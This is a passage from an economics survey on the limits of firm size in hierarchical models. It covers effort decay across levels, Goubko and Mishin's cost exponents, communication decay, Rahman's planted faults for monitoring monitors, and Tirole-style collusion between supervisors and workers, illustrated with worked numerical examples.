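As a firm adds levels, output per worker levels off above zero if the shortfalls (1 minus effort) add up to a finite total, and falls toward zero if they don't. Shortfalls of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, and output per worker levels off at about 29% of full output. Shortfalls of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink with rank, but too slowly to have a finite total, and output per worker in a firm with n levels is 1/(n + 1).

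To see what pay can achieve, let the burden be v(a) = c·a/(1 − a), where c sets the scale. Working half the week has a burden of c, working 0.9 of it 9c, and working 0.99 of it 99c. The burden grows without limit as a approaches 1, so nobody will work a full week. Let the span be 5, and suppose the owner pays enough to bring effort at level k to 1 − 0.4^k. Production workers then work 0.6 of the week, their supervisors 0.84, and the next two levels 0.936 and 0.974.

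Output per worker never falls below 45% of full output, however many levels the firm has. Pay rises steeply, from 7.5c for production workers to 26c, 73c and 190c at the next three levels, and then by a factor of about 2.5 with each further step. But each layer has only a fifth as many people as the one below. Per production worker, the people at level k cost

25c(0.5^k − 0.2^k),

and the whole firm's wages never exceed 18.75c. Of this, 3.75c makes up for the burden of the work and 15c is rent. If supervisors' idle hours also reduced the chance of detection, as they do in Calvo and Wellisz's model, the ceiling would rise only to about 20.6c.

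The table compares this firm with one in which everyone works 0.8 of the week regardless of rank. P is 100 and c is 1 in both firms, and all figures are per production worker.

| Layers | Effort of 0.8 at every level: revenue | Wages | Profit | Effort rising with rank: revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 51.2 | 24.8 | 26.4 | 47.2 | 15.7 | 31.5 |
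| 5 | 32.8 | 25.0 | 7.8 | 45.5 | 18.0 | 27.5 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 25.0 | 1.2 | 45.3 | 18.4 | 26.9 |
| 7 | 21.0 | 25.0 | −4.0 | 45.2 | 18.6 | 26.7 |

If effort is the same in every layer, total profit peaks at 24,300 with five layers, and a firm with seven layers loses money. If effort rises towards the top, profit per production worker settles at about 26.4 as layers are added. Total profit then grows without limit, because each new layer multiplies the workforce by five.

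An owner who chose the best effort at each level would arrive at much the same pattern. Suppose the owner raises effort at one level by 1%. Revenue also rises by 1%, because every worker's output depends on that level. With this burden, the layer's pay has to rise by 1/(1 − a) per cent. It pays to keep raising effort until the extra revenue equals the extra pay, which happens when

wage bill of the layer = (1 − a) × revenue.

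A layer that works 0.9 of the week therefore receives 10% of revenue in wages. Wages in a profitable firm total less than 100% of revenue, so the shortfalls in effort (1 minus effort) across all levels must add up to less than 1. If effort never rose above 0.95, the shortfalls would reach 1 by the twentieth level. A firm with many levels can therefore be profitable only if effort near the top gets very close to 1, and effort cannot stay below any fixed limit under 1 as the firm grows.

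The next table shows the best choices for firms of three heights, again with a span of 5, P = 100 and c = 1.

| Layers | Production workers' effort | Their pay | Effort in the top layer | Pay in the top layer | Profit per production worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.776 | 17.4 | 0.776 | 17.4 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 0.755 | 15.4 | 0.945 | 86 | 36.6 |
| 6 | 0.749 | 14.9 | 0.995 | 962 | 31.5 |

The changes match Qian's results. As the firm grows, production workers work slightly less for slightly lower pay, while people at the top work almost all week for much higher pay. Near the top of a tall firm, pay rises by a factor of about 2.2 per level, which is the square root of the span. Because this factor is well below the span, each layer costs less in total than the one below it.

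But this firm can grow forever only because its workers bring in a lot compared with the burden of their work. At a span of 5, growth pays without limit only if P is above about 36c. If P is 30c, the best firm with one layer earns 53c, two layers earn 82c, three earn 63c, and four make a loss, so the best size is 25 production workers. The limit therefore holds only for firms whose workers are modestly productive, although Mookherjee treats it as general. For more productive firms, growth always pays, as Chen argues and as Goubko and Mishin do too.

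The result also depends on how quickly the burden of effort rises towards infinity near a full week. If it grew as fast as e^(1/(1 − a)), no affordable pay would shrink the shortfalls quickly enough at a span of 5, and output per worker would fall slowly towards zero. An owner who could keep widening the spans towards the top would avoid this decline, because the highest managers would be so few that the firm could pay them almost anything. The burden of effort therefore only weakly limits the size of a firm with productive workers. A stronger limit would require losses that higher pay at the top can't shrink fast enough, or at all.

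### Supervision that gets harder as the group grows

In Qian's model, a manager's burden is the same however many people the manager is responsible for. In Goubko and Mishin's model, it grows with the size of the group below the manager. Output depends on the same product of efforts as in Qian's model, but supervisors observe effort perfectly and report it honestly. The firm therefore needs no random checks and pays people just enough to compensate them for the burden of their work, so they earn no rents.

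Let μ_i be the size of the group under a manager's i-th direct subordinate, measured by the number of production workers times the output planned for each. Let ξ_i be the effort the manager puts into controlling that subordinate, from 0 to 1. Goubko and Mishin set the manager's cost at

[Σ μ_i^λ · (−ln ξ_i)^(−δ)]^ε.

The sum inside the brackets is the manager's workload. The exponent λ determines how quickly the workload grows with the size of the group, and is low when problems are so routine that large groups are only slightly harder to run than small ones. The exponent δ determines how quickly the workload grows as control approaches perfection. ε determines how quickly cost grows with workload, and is lower for more capable managers.

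Goubko and Mishin combine these into two exponents:

α = (λ + δ)/(1 + δ) and β = ε(1 + δ)/(1 + εδ).

(Their β has nothing to do with the ratio of pay between levels.) If the value of the firm's product grows in proportion to the number of workers, profit first rises and then falls with size whenever

αβ > 1.

When αβ is below 1, there may be no limit on firm size. Multiplying out the two exponents reduces the condition for a limit to λε > 1. If a group doubles in size, the cost of controlling it to the same standard rises by a factor of 2^(λε), so the firm has a best size if controlling twice as many people costs more than twice as much.

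The reason is again the size of the loss at each level. The best value of −ln ξ, which is close to 1 − ξ when that shortfall is small, is proportional to μ^(αβ − 1). When αβ is below 1, managers of larger groups lose a smaller share of output, as in the example of effort rising with rank. That example is very nearly the special case λ = 0 and δ = ε = 1, where αβ is 1/2. When αβ equals 1, this share is the same at every level, as Williamson assumed. When αβ is above 1, it grows towards the top.

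Goubko and Mishin look for values of λ and ε that would produce both spans between 4 and 10 and the observed link between managers' pay and the size of their units. With δ at 0.1, they find a λ between 0.05 and 0.25 and an ε between 1.15 and 1.60. The product λε is then at most 0.4, far below the 1 needed for a limit on firm size, which suggests that real firms fall in the case without a limit. With λ = 0.15 and ε = 1.4, for instance, the best span is 4.8, and the loss at each level is about a third of the loss at the level below.

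Goubko and Mishin nevertheless say that both cases are possible with reasonable values, and that better estimates are needed to decide between them. This is inconsistent with their introduction of ε as a number between 0 and 1, because αβ could never exceed 1 if λ and ε were both in that range. Their formula for the best span also requires ε above 1, so the stated range is probably a mistake.

Values that do produce a limit imply implausible pay for managers. With λ = 0.8, ε = 1.7 and δ = 0.1, the best span is about 10 and losses double with each step up, but managers' pay also rises more than twentyfold at every level. No study has found anything like that. The estimates rest on pay alone, so the limit could still exist if firms paid managers for something other than the burden of their work.

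### Communication that decays over time

Pay helps even less when information degrades without anybody shirking. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) returns to Williamson's account of garbled messages and simulates one link in the chain of command over time, between a boss and an honest subordinate who does everything the boss asks.

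The boss starts with perfect information, then sends orders and a request for news. The quality of both is limited by what the boss already knows, and some of each gets garbled on the way. The subordinate answers the garbled request, and the answer gets garbled too. The boss also receives some routine data, such as cash flows and stock levels, that doesn't depend on asking the right question. The boss bases the next round on what they now know.

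The outcome depends on how the quality of the answer responds to the quality of the request. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn first made the two proportional. Control fluctuated but never collapsed, which they considered unrealistic. They then changed the relationship to a power law with an exponent of 1.2, so that poor requests produce disproportionately poor answers. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently, at unpredictable times, in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods each. The other two collapsed when run for longer.

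A simplified version shows why such a small change matters. Suppose information in the next round is 0.95 times the present level plus 0.06 of routine data, up to a maximum of 1. If a bad round takes information down to 0.90, the next round raises it to 0.915, and it then climbs back to 1. If the present level is instead raised to the power 1.2 before multiplying, information still recovers from 0.95, but from 0.90 it falls to 0.897 and keeps falling to about 0.19. The tipping point is near 0.92, so a link can work well for years until a run of bad luck takes information below that level.

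When control falls far enough, Williamson's formula gives a best height of one level, meaning the owner alone. Taller firms are also more likely to have a link collapse. If each link independently has an 80% chance of collapsing within 100 periods, a chain of three links has less than a 1% chance of surviving that long intact.

The evidence for this kind of collapse is thin. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe the model as a gross simplification that doesn't prove anything, and they chose the power of 1.2 themselves after the proportional version failed to collapse. They support this choice with experiments by Bartlett and later psychologists, in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. Those experiments support a power above 1 but don't show how far above. The collapse depends just as much on the routine data. In the simplified version, increasing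 them from 0.06 to 0.20 would let information recover from any level.

The model also leaves out most ways of repairing a link, such as the owner visiting the shop floor, replacing a manager or asking two people the same question. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn answer that some information always has to travel between the bottom and the top, and that a boss who lacks the relevant facts can't diagnose the problem. They reject an earlier model by Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, in which monitoring corrects errors as messages pass along and firms can grow without losing efficiency. Their reason is that a copy can't be more faithful than the original. But a message can become more accurate if the person passing it on knows something else about the subject, as when a foreman who receives an order for 10,000 left shoes and no right ones can guess that head office meant pairs.

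They also dismiss Calvo and Wellisz's theory as mathematically refuted, citing a 1981 paper by Camacho and White. But the copying argument is valid under its stated assumptions, as the direct calculation of profit with three layers confirms.

Delay is another loss that higher pay can't easily remove. Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* models administrators who need time to process information, so decisions that pass through more offices rest on older facts. Managers may work as hard as they can and have accurate information, but that information is out of date. Letting lower offices decide for themselves allows the hierarchy to grow larger, but the accumulated delay and the cost of administration together still limit its size.

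### Limits set by the market

Many economists who model firms of finite size now take the limit from outside the hierarchy. *Management Quality and Firm Hierarchy in Industry Equilibrium* (Chen 2017), like its earlier version, relies on demand for this limit. In Chen's model, supervision affects the cost of production, but managers' effort doesn't multiply output as it does in Qian's model.

Supervision can still have a large effect on firm size by lowering costs. Suppose customers buy about 4% more of a product when its price drops by 1%. If better supervision lowers the cost of each unit by 10%, and the firm cuts its price by the same percentage, sales grow by about 52%. Chen fitted the earlier version to American data and calculated that a 22% improvement in firms' ability to monitor and motivate people would raise average employment by 72%.

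In Chen's model, most of the gains go to firms with many layers because their costs rise more slowly as they expand. Those firms take customers from smaller ones, and the weakest shut down. Chen finds that this shift disappears if every firm has the same number of layers, so the ability to add layers affects the whole industry even though it doesn't limit any one firm's size.

Chen and Suen (2017), in *The Comparative Statics of Optimal Hierarchies*, get a similar result by assuming diminishing returns, so that each additional production worker adds less output than the one before. They also set a maximum number of layers in advance, so their model can't be used to show that a maximum exists. But it does predict that a firm near its best size adds or drops only one layer after a small change in conditions. If the firm drops one, spans widen and pay rises at the remaining levels. They cite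 studies of firms' records which found that most firms that reorganize change by one layer, and that pay rises at the remaining levels when a firm removes one.

In *Dynamic Hierarchies and Organizational Capital*, Zou (2025) studies firm growth over time instead of a single best size. To maximize the value of all future profits, the owner chooses effort, pay, monitoring, spans and depth, and invests in organizational capital, the accumulated practices and know-how that make a firm work better. Zou shows that such a firm can settle into balanced growth. Higher productivity or cheaper monitoring leads to more effort, wider spans and deeper hierarchies.

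Chen, Zou and Meagher thus all predict that firms become taller or larger as supervision improves. Chen points out that better information technology has the opposite effect in a rival group of models, where managers exist to solve problems that their subordinates can't. In those models, technology that helps subordinates solve more problems themselves lets the firm remove layers. Records of how firms reorganize after adopting new technology could help distinguish the two explanations if they show whether the technology made work easier to check or easier to do without help.

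## Supervisors who can be judged only through the people below them

Calvo and Wellisz's copying argument works only if the firm can discover a supervisor's true hours. If nobody can see whether a supervisor is looking, the firm has to base the supervisor's pay on something else.

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, gives the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and has no time to check the till, so she hires Bob to compare the cash in it with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays the bonus for reporting a match, he will report that instead. If his pay is the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he has no reason to count the money either. Earlier economists had recommended this kind of flat pay, but Rahman points out that it fails if checking takes any effort.

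Economists have proposed several substitutes for watching supervisors directly, and the cost of these substitutes decides whether the firm can still grow.

### Auditing the workers at the bottom

The firm can audit production workers and hold their supervisor responsible for what the audit finds. Datta explains that if a supervisor has worked reasonably hard, the layers below should have worked reasonably well too, and production should be good.

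In one abstract, Datta concludes that this makes growth harder, but another abstract, in a library database, suggests that a growing firm may easily avoid losing control, especially when supervisory effort is not directly visible. Mookherjee also reads Datta as showing that the copying argument survives "under plausible assumptions", but doesn't list them.

A simple example shows what those assumptions would have to cover. Let r be the chance that a boss's idleness leads any one direct subordinate to stop working too. If a foreman rests, an audit of one worker on the team finds idleness with probability r. If the foreman's manager rests, the idleness must spread through two links to reach a production worker, so the probability is r². For a boss at level k, with production workers at level 1, it is r^(k−1).

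Suppose that each boss has time to pick one of s direct subordinates and audit one production worker somewhere below that person. The subordinate loses the whole wage if the worker is idle. The lowest wage that makes someone at level k do the job is then

w = s·v/r^(k−1).

Pay rises by a factor of 1/r with each level, so the firm can grow without limit only if 1/r is smaller than the span, s. This requires r·s to be above 1, so an idle boss must on average spoil the work of more than one direct subordinate. Workers must also bring in enough to cover the wages.

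The table uses a span of 5, a burden v of 1, and production workers who each bring in 20. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance that idleness passes down one link (r) | Wages per production worker, 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | Most profitable number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 155.0 | 2 |

When r is 0.8, watching supervisors directly would cost at most 6.25 per production worker, and judging them through their workers costs barely more. In this example, the firm can grow without limit as long as r is above about 0.27.

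Surprise checks make a high r harder to achieve. Subordinates who can't tell when their boss is checking won't notice right away if the boss stops, so they keep working and an audit finds nothing wrong. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a model of delegated monitoring, assumes that potential offenders have a good idea of their chance of being caught, even though the authority that appointed the monitor doesn't. That may be true of people who have worked under the same foreman for years, but it is less likely to be true of people in their first month under one.

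Halac and Prat (2016), in *Managerial Attention and Worker Performance*, describe a slower route. In their model, a manager can invest in a way to recognize good work, but it may break down without the worker knowing. The longer the worker goes without recognition, the more they suspect that nobody is watching, and the less they work. A firm that judged its supervisors over a year would therefore detect more idleness than one that judged them weekly. But the delays add up in a tall firm. If each level took three months to notice, the idleness of a boss at level 5 would take a year to affect the production workers.

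The owner could also judge managers by the total output of their divisions. One worker's broken machine hardly matters in a large division, so an idle manager may be easier to detect there than in a small one. With a span of 5 and independent luck, the drop in output caused by an idle manager grows relative to ordinary variation with each level, as long as r is above about 0.45. But a late delivery of steel affects every worker at once, so adding up more workers doesn't cancel it out. If most bad luck is like this, idleness near the top becomes steadily harder to distinguish from misfortune. Datta's warning about growth and Mookherjee's more optimistic reading could both be right, for firms with different kinds of work.

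### Supervisors who check each other

A firm can avoid a long chain from top to bottom by adding new groups alongside the existing ones. Mookherjee describes an unpublished 1999 model by Masatoshi Tsumagari in which the firm grows this way and its size has no limit under reasonable conditions. Supervisors in the model have overlapping groups, and the firm compares each supervisor's reports with those of neighbouring supervisors. Most models of hierarchy give each employee exactly one boss, but Datta notes that theorists do this for convenience and that real firms also use other forms.

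To see why the cost stays constant, suppose that every worker belongs to two supervisors' groups, and each group has five workers. The firm then has two supervisors for every five workers. Both supervisors count the parts that each worker finishes, and ten different counts are equally likely. The firm picks one worker from the group at random and pays the supervisor only if the two counts agree. A supervisor who guesses has a 10% chance of matching a neighbour who really counted, so looking pays when

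w − v ≥ 0.1w.

The wage is therefore 1.11v, and supervision costs 0.44v per production worker, whether the firm has 50 workers or 50,000.

The scheme works less well when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose supervisors report only whether each worker is working, and 95% of workers are. A supervisor who reports "working" every time without checking will agree with an honest neighbour 95% of the time. The wage needed to make checking worthwhile rises to 20v, and if everyone works, no wage is high enough.

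Two neighbouring supervisors could also both write "working" without looking, and their reports would agree. If one does this, the other gains nothing by looking, so the comparison motivates only a supervisor who expects the neighbour to look. The firm also needs somebody to compare the reports, though matching two columns of numbers leaves a record that others can check.

### When there is nothing to find

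The problem of guessing is worst in a well-run firm. Suppose a supervisor has five workers who always work, and checking one of them takes effort equivalent to losing 1 in pay. The firm pays the supervisor x for reporting "working" and y for reporting "shirking". A supervisor who checks a worker and tells the truth gets x − 1, while one who rests and writes "working" gets x. Resting is better by 1 however large x is. Raising y doesn't help, because an honest supervisor never finds any shirking to report.

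If supervisors look only to find shirking, they have no reason to look when everybody is working. Workers who realize this will stop working, so the firm can't keep everybody working all the time.

The amount that remains depends on who does the checking. *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (Strausz, 1997) compares an owner who monitors in person with one who hires a supervisor. Both would use the same methods, neither can promise in advance to monitor, and only the person who monitors sees the result. Strausz finds that hiring a supervisor is more profitable, partly because the owner can adjust the supervisor's incentive to monitor but not their own. As Rahman points out, the model assumes that the supervisor finds hard evidence and so can't invent an offence.

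For example, suppose workers earn 5, bring in 10 when they work, and find working a burden of 1. The owner checks one worker in five and saves a wage of 5 for each shirker caught. Each check is a burden of 1 to the owner, so checking is worthwhile only if at least 20% of workers shirk. If fewer shirked, the owner would stop checking and shirking would rise again. A supervisor who receives a bounty of 20 for each proven case will check even if only 5% of workers shirk. Profit per worker is then 4.35 after subtracting the bounties, compared with 3.00 after subtracting the burden of checking when the owner does it.

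Delegation also lets the owner commit to a wider range of wages. For instance, an owner who alone sees the evidence might hide proof of good work to avoid paying a bonus, but a supervisor who doesn't pay the bonus has less reason to hide it. *Delegation as Commitment*, an article on tax audits by Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), shows that a government that can't commit to the details of its audits can do as well as one that can, if it delegates audit policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly visible totals.

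These results have limits. Strausz finds that collusion between supervisor and worker reduces the gain from commitment, but delegation remains profitable. Vafaï, in *Delegation and Opportunism*, finds that delegated monitoring beats monitoring by the owner as long as only one form of opportunism is possible in the hierarchy.

A supervisor who earns bounties for hard evidence of shirking doesn't need a supervisor, so the cost per production worker doesn't rise with the size of the firm. In the example, that cost is 0.2 in bounties and 0.5 in lost output. But bounties work only when shirking can be proved, for example with a photograph of an empty bench.

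### Overseers who already know the result

The timing of a check affects whether anyone makes it. *Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) compares checks made before the owner has information about the result with checks made afterwards. Incentives to work conflict with incentives to verify, because the more reliably people work, the less a check is likely to find. Checking afterwards worsens this conflict and requires pay to depend more steeply on results.

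*Oversight and Hierarchies* (Landa and Le Bihan, 2015) finds a more extreme effect in a chain of overseers, such as the one between voters and a government agency. Each overseer can spend resources to investigate what the agent at the bottom did, then keeps or dismisses the person directly below. Voters see only these decisions and the final result. If overseers already know the result when they decide, none of them investigates. They can keep subordinates after a success and dismiss them after a failure, as voters would have done without the overseers.

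Overseers who have to decide before the result arrives may investigate to predict it. Suppose that a hard-working agent succeeds 90% of the time in good conditions and 30% in bad ones, and that the two are equally likely. An overseer keeps their job only by retaining an agent who then succeeds or dismissing one who then fails. An overseer who doesn't investigate does best to predict success, and is right 60% of the time. One who finds out the conditions is right 80% of the time.

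However, this overseer dismisses hard-working agents whenever conditions are bad, which weakens an agent's reason to work. Landa and Le Bihan find that this kind of problem limits a single overseer's ability to induce high effort. A second overseer can help by judging whether the first rewarded effort and punished its absence. Further overseers can increase the effort of everyone below them, but only while the highest remains uncertain enough about the result to investigate. The model has just one person at each level, so it can't show how many production workers a firm could support, but it does show that adding a level can strengthen control as well as weaken it.

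### Planting something to find

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz raised the question of how to pay monitors and proposed giving the monitor the firm's profit. Rahman objects that such a monitor pays the workers' wages and so would gain by reporting that they hadn't worked.

Rahman instead has the owner plant faults. On some nights, Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012), the version published two years later, describes this as making the monitor responsible for the monitoring.

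The same method works in a firm. Let Friday be a worker and Robinson a monitor, and let each bear a burden of 1 if he does his job. The owner asks Friday to work with probability μ, and otherwise secretly asks him to rest. Robinson earns 1/μ if he correctly reports work and 1/(1 − μ) if he correctly reports rest. He earns nothing if his report doesn't match what the owner asked Friday to do.

When μ is 0.95, Robinson earns 1.05 for correctly reporting work and 20 for correctly reporting rest. The table shows what he can expect when the owner asks him to check.

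| What Robinson does | Expected pay | Burden | Pay minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rests and always reports work | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rests and always reports rest | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Robinson is exactly indifferent between looking and resting, so slightly higher payments make him prefer to look. The unequal payments save the owner a lot of money. If every correct report earned the same wage, Robinson could rest, always report work, and still be right 95% of the time. To make him look, the owner would have to pay 20 for each correct report, instead of about 2 on average.

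Part of the cost to the owner is lost output. If Friday brings in 10 when he works, asking him to rest 5% of the time reduces output by 0.5 on average. Planting faults less often reduces the loss but requires larger prizes. At a rate of 1%, the prize for a correct report of rest is 100. If the firm could never pay more than 20 for one report, it would have to plant faults at least 5% of the time. Rahman therefore says the firm can approach, but not reach, full effort from Friday with hardly any monitoring.

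Rahman suggests that the firm could avoid the loss by asking Friday to do something harmless, such as changing the colour of his socks. This would show that Robinson had looked at Friday, but not that he had judged the quality of Friday's work, which is harder to observe.

Unlike an efficiency wage, Rahman's contract pays Friday only when a check finds him working. If the owner checks one week in five, Friday earns 5 in that week and nothing in the other four, for an average of 1 a week, which equals his burden. The rent disappears, but few people would accept a job that paid them in only one week out of five, chosen at random.

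Organizations already use planted faults. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which adds images of bombs to airport inspectors' screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where employers mix in images whose quality they already know. In both cases the job is to inspect images, and the employer knows the right answer for the planted ones. Other examples test workers more than monitors. For instance, police departments dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

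### Who monitors the monitor's monitor

Planted faults also stop the endless chain of monitors. Rahman divides a monitor's possible ways of cheating into two groups. Some would change the pattern of reports in at least some circumstances, and the owner can discourage these by planting faults and paying for correct answers. Others would leave the pattern unchanged whatever the workers did. For example, a supervisor might watch the shop floor from the canteen window and see everything just as clearly. The firm doesn't need to prevent this, because the supervisor still catches shirkers just as often. Rahman proves that the chain of cheating on cheating ends if people have a finite number of possible actions.

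The owner might also cheat by lying about what Friday was supposed to do. Rahman adds a second worker, Saturday, and has all payments pass between Robinson and the two workers. The owner then neither gains nor loses money, so has no reason to lie and doesn't need a monitor.

A firm that uses planted faults therefore needs only one layer of supervisors. Suppose each supervisor has five workers, checks one at random, and reports the result. Workers earn the efficiency wage of 5, including those whom the owner asks to rest. With faults planted 5% of the time, each worker brings in 9.5 on average and the supervisor costs 0.4 per worker, so profit per production worker is 4.1 at any firm size. Rahman assumes that sending secret instructions and comparing them with reports costs nothing. That is reasonable if a simple random procedure can do both, but less so if each fault takes careful preparation.

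If the firm needs several layers for other reasons, it can also ask supervisors to rest now and then, to test whether their own bosses notice. If subordinates don't notice that their supervisor is resting, they keep working and the firm loses no output. But if everyone below stops too, and the owner plants faults 5% of the time at each level, output per worker in a firm with n layers falls to 0.95^n of the full amount, which is the compounding loss Williamson described.

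This limit is very weak. Supervisors who earn 2 on average add at most 0.5 to the wage bill per production worker, bringing it to at most 5.5. Revenue per production worker stays above 5.5 until the twelfth layer, so the best firm has eleven layers and almost 49 million production workers. The owner could also plant fewer faults near the top and offer larger prizes there, keeping the expected cost of each supervisor at 2. If the rate of planted faults halved with each level up, output would never fall below about 90% of its full level.

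Audits of production workers show how well managers at every level are doing their jobs only if people quickly notice an idle boss. If nobody notices, these audits reveal little, but the owner can plant a fault by asking a manager to rest, without losing output. It is therefore hard to limit the size of a firm that can choose between the two methods merely by making supervisors' effort invisible. But planted faults depend on secrecy, and Rahman acknowledges that both men could avoid work if Friday told Robinson what the owner had asked him to do.

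## Supervisors who hide what they find

Random checks also fail if the worker pays the supervisor to keep quiet. Economists call a secret agreement to hide a supervisor's findings collusion. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, points out that Calvo and Wellisz rule this out by assuming that supervisors report honestly.

Supervisors who hide what they find are seldom paid in cash, which would be easy to prove. Workers can reward a lenient foreman by not striking or complaining to the foreman's superiors. Defence contractors give jobs to officials who dealt with them. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and gave little reliable information about their shops.

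### What silence is worth to a worker

Most later work builds on the model in Tirole's published version of 1986. In Mookherjee's account, a worker's output depends on effort and on conditions, which are either good or bad. The worker knows the conditions before choosing how hard to work, but the owner sees only the revenue. A supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions and can hide it but not forge it.

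Suppose a full week's effort brings in revenue of 10, good conditions add 4, and conditions are good one time in three. Let the burden of effort a be v(a) = 6.25a², where a is the fraction of a full week's effort. The most efficient effort is 0.8, because at that point a little more work would add as much burden as revenue. In bad conditions, that effort brings in 8 at a burden of 4.

If the owner pays 4 for revenue of 8, a worker in good conditions can bring in the same 8 with an effort of 0.4. The burden is then only 1, which leaves the worker 3 better off. To get an effort of 0.8 in good conditions too, the owner must let the worker keep that 3 as a rent. More generally, if the owner asks for effort a in bad conditions, the rent in good conditions is

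v(a) − v(a − 0.4) = 5a − 1.

The owner can lower the rent by asking for less in bad conditions. This lowers output two times in three and saves rent one time in three, so the best choice satisfies (2/3)(10 − 12.5a) = (1/3) × 5. The owner then asks for a = 0.6 in bad conditions, pays a rent of 2 in good conditions, and earns 4.50 on average.

Suppose the owner now hires an honest supervisor, who finds proof of good conditions in half the cases in which they occur. With proof, the owner can demand an effort of 0.8 for a payment of 4, which includes no rent. Because the owner now pays rent only one time in six, asking for more effort in bad conditions becomes worthwhile. Effort in bad conditions rises to 0.7, the rent rises to 2.50, and profit before the supervisor's pay rises to 4.88.

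If a supervisor has proof against a worker, the worker loses 2.50 when the owner sees it, so the worker would pay up to 2.50 to keep it hidden. A supervisor on a flat salary loses nothing by agreeing to hide it.

### The reward that prevents the bribe

The owner can outbid the worker by paying the supervisor 2.50 for each proof of good conditions. If the supervisor gets only a fraction k of the value the worker gives up in favours, a reward of k times the rent is enough.

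The owner saves 2.50 on the worker but spends it on the supervisor, so any gain depends on the supervisor's ordinary pay. Suppose the supervisor is a foreman whom the firm already employs for other duties at a salary of 1. The reward comes one time in six, so it is worth 0.42 on average. If the foreman doesn't mind risk, the owner can cut the salary to 0.58 and leave the foreman as well off as before. Preventing the bribe then costs nothing. Mookherjee compares this to selling the firm to the supervisor, who keeps whatever the proof saves and pays for that right in advance.

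Most people do mind risk. If the foreman's wellbeing is the square root of pay, the foreman accepts the job with the same reward only if pay averages 1.13, so the owner pays an extra 0.13 to compensate for the uncertainty. A smaller rent reduces the bribe, the reward and the uncertainty, so the owner again asks for less effort in bad conditions, and the best level is now about 0.65.

| Arrangement | Effort in bad conditions | Worker's rent in good conditions without proof | Reward for proof | Profit before the supervisor's ordinary pay |
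|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0.60 | 2.00 | – | 4.50 |
| Honest supervisor | 0.70 | 2.50 | 0 | 4.88 |
| Bribable, doesn't mind risk | 0.70 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 4.88 |
| Bribable, dislikes risk | 0.65 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 4.76 |
| Bribable, salary can't be cut | 0.60 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.50 |

In the last row, the reward costs exactly what the proof saves, so the owner gains nothing from the supervisor. The same is true of any firm that hires someone only to look for proof. The rewards cost at least as much on average as the proof saves, so the owner could profit only by charging the supervisor a fee for the job, which limited liability rules out.

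*Redundant Bureaucracy or Efficient Supervision*, a student paper by Xiong (2022), works through a simpler version in which pay can't be negative. It finds that the supervisor's value to the owner is proportional to 1 − k, so the supervisor is worth having only because bribery is wasteful. If the supervisor and the subordinate could trade favours at full value (k = 1), the owner would gain nothing from having a supervisor.

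A supervisor has no reason to hide proof of bad conditions, because both the supervisor and the worker want the owner to see it. Mookherjee notes that a supervisor who can't bear any risk may still be worth hiring for this reason, if the job costs the firm little. With this proof, the owner can ask for an effort of 0.8 in bad conditions, and a worker in good conditions can't get the same terms by pretending that conditions are bad.

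The model depends heavily on the supervisor being unable to forge proof. A foreman who could fake proof of good conditions would collect the reward every week. Xiong cites a 1999 result by Baliga that hiring a supervisor can still be profitable when the owner can't verify the supervisor's reports.

Tirole also suggests ways to make favours harder to trade. People who work together for years can repay each other later, so firms may gain by moving supervisors around or by hiring consultants who will soon leave. A foreman with a fixed sum of bonuses to divide can't be generous to everyone, although he can still favour his friends.

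### Heavier punishments and outside auditors

A large enough fine removes the rent and the need for layers if supervisors are honest. But if supervisors can collude with workers, a large fine also gives a worker more reason to pay for silence, and one facing a fine of 999v would offer a supervisor almost that much.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) studies this problem with shareholders, a manager and auditors. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager can offer, and therefore the cost of preventing bribery. They find that shareholders should stop short of maximum deterrence. Output stays below its efficient level even if punishments have no upper limit, audits cost nothing and nobody minds risk.

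In their model the firm can use inside auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, and outside auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may have the firm send in outside auditors at random. In the example above, suppose an inside auditor would lose 10 if an outsider exposed the hidden proof. Sending an outsider one time in ten then lowers the reward needed from 2.50 to 1.50. The outsider has to come only when the insider reports finding nothing, since proof of good conditions needs no further checking.

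Mishra (2000) notes in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement* that the outside auditor is honest by assumption. That may be reasonable for an accounting firm that visits once, but it is less reasonable for another layer of the same company, whose members see the people they check every day.

### Rewards in a growing firm

Tirole's firm has one worker, so none of this yet applies to firm size. But the same kind of reward can be added to Calvo and Wellisz's example of random checks, in which everyone works 0.8 of the week and expects to earn 5. A worker who is caught loses 1.2, so the firm has to pay the supervisor 1.2 for each proven shortfall. Supervisors find a shortfall in five of every six checks, so the reward averages 1 per person checked.

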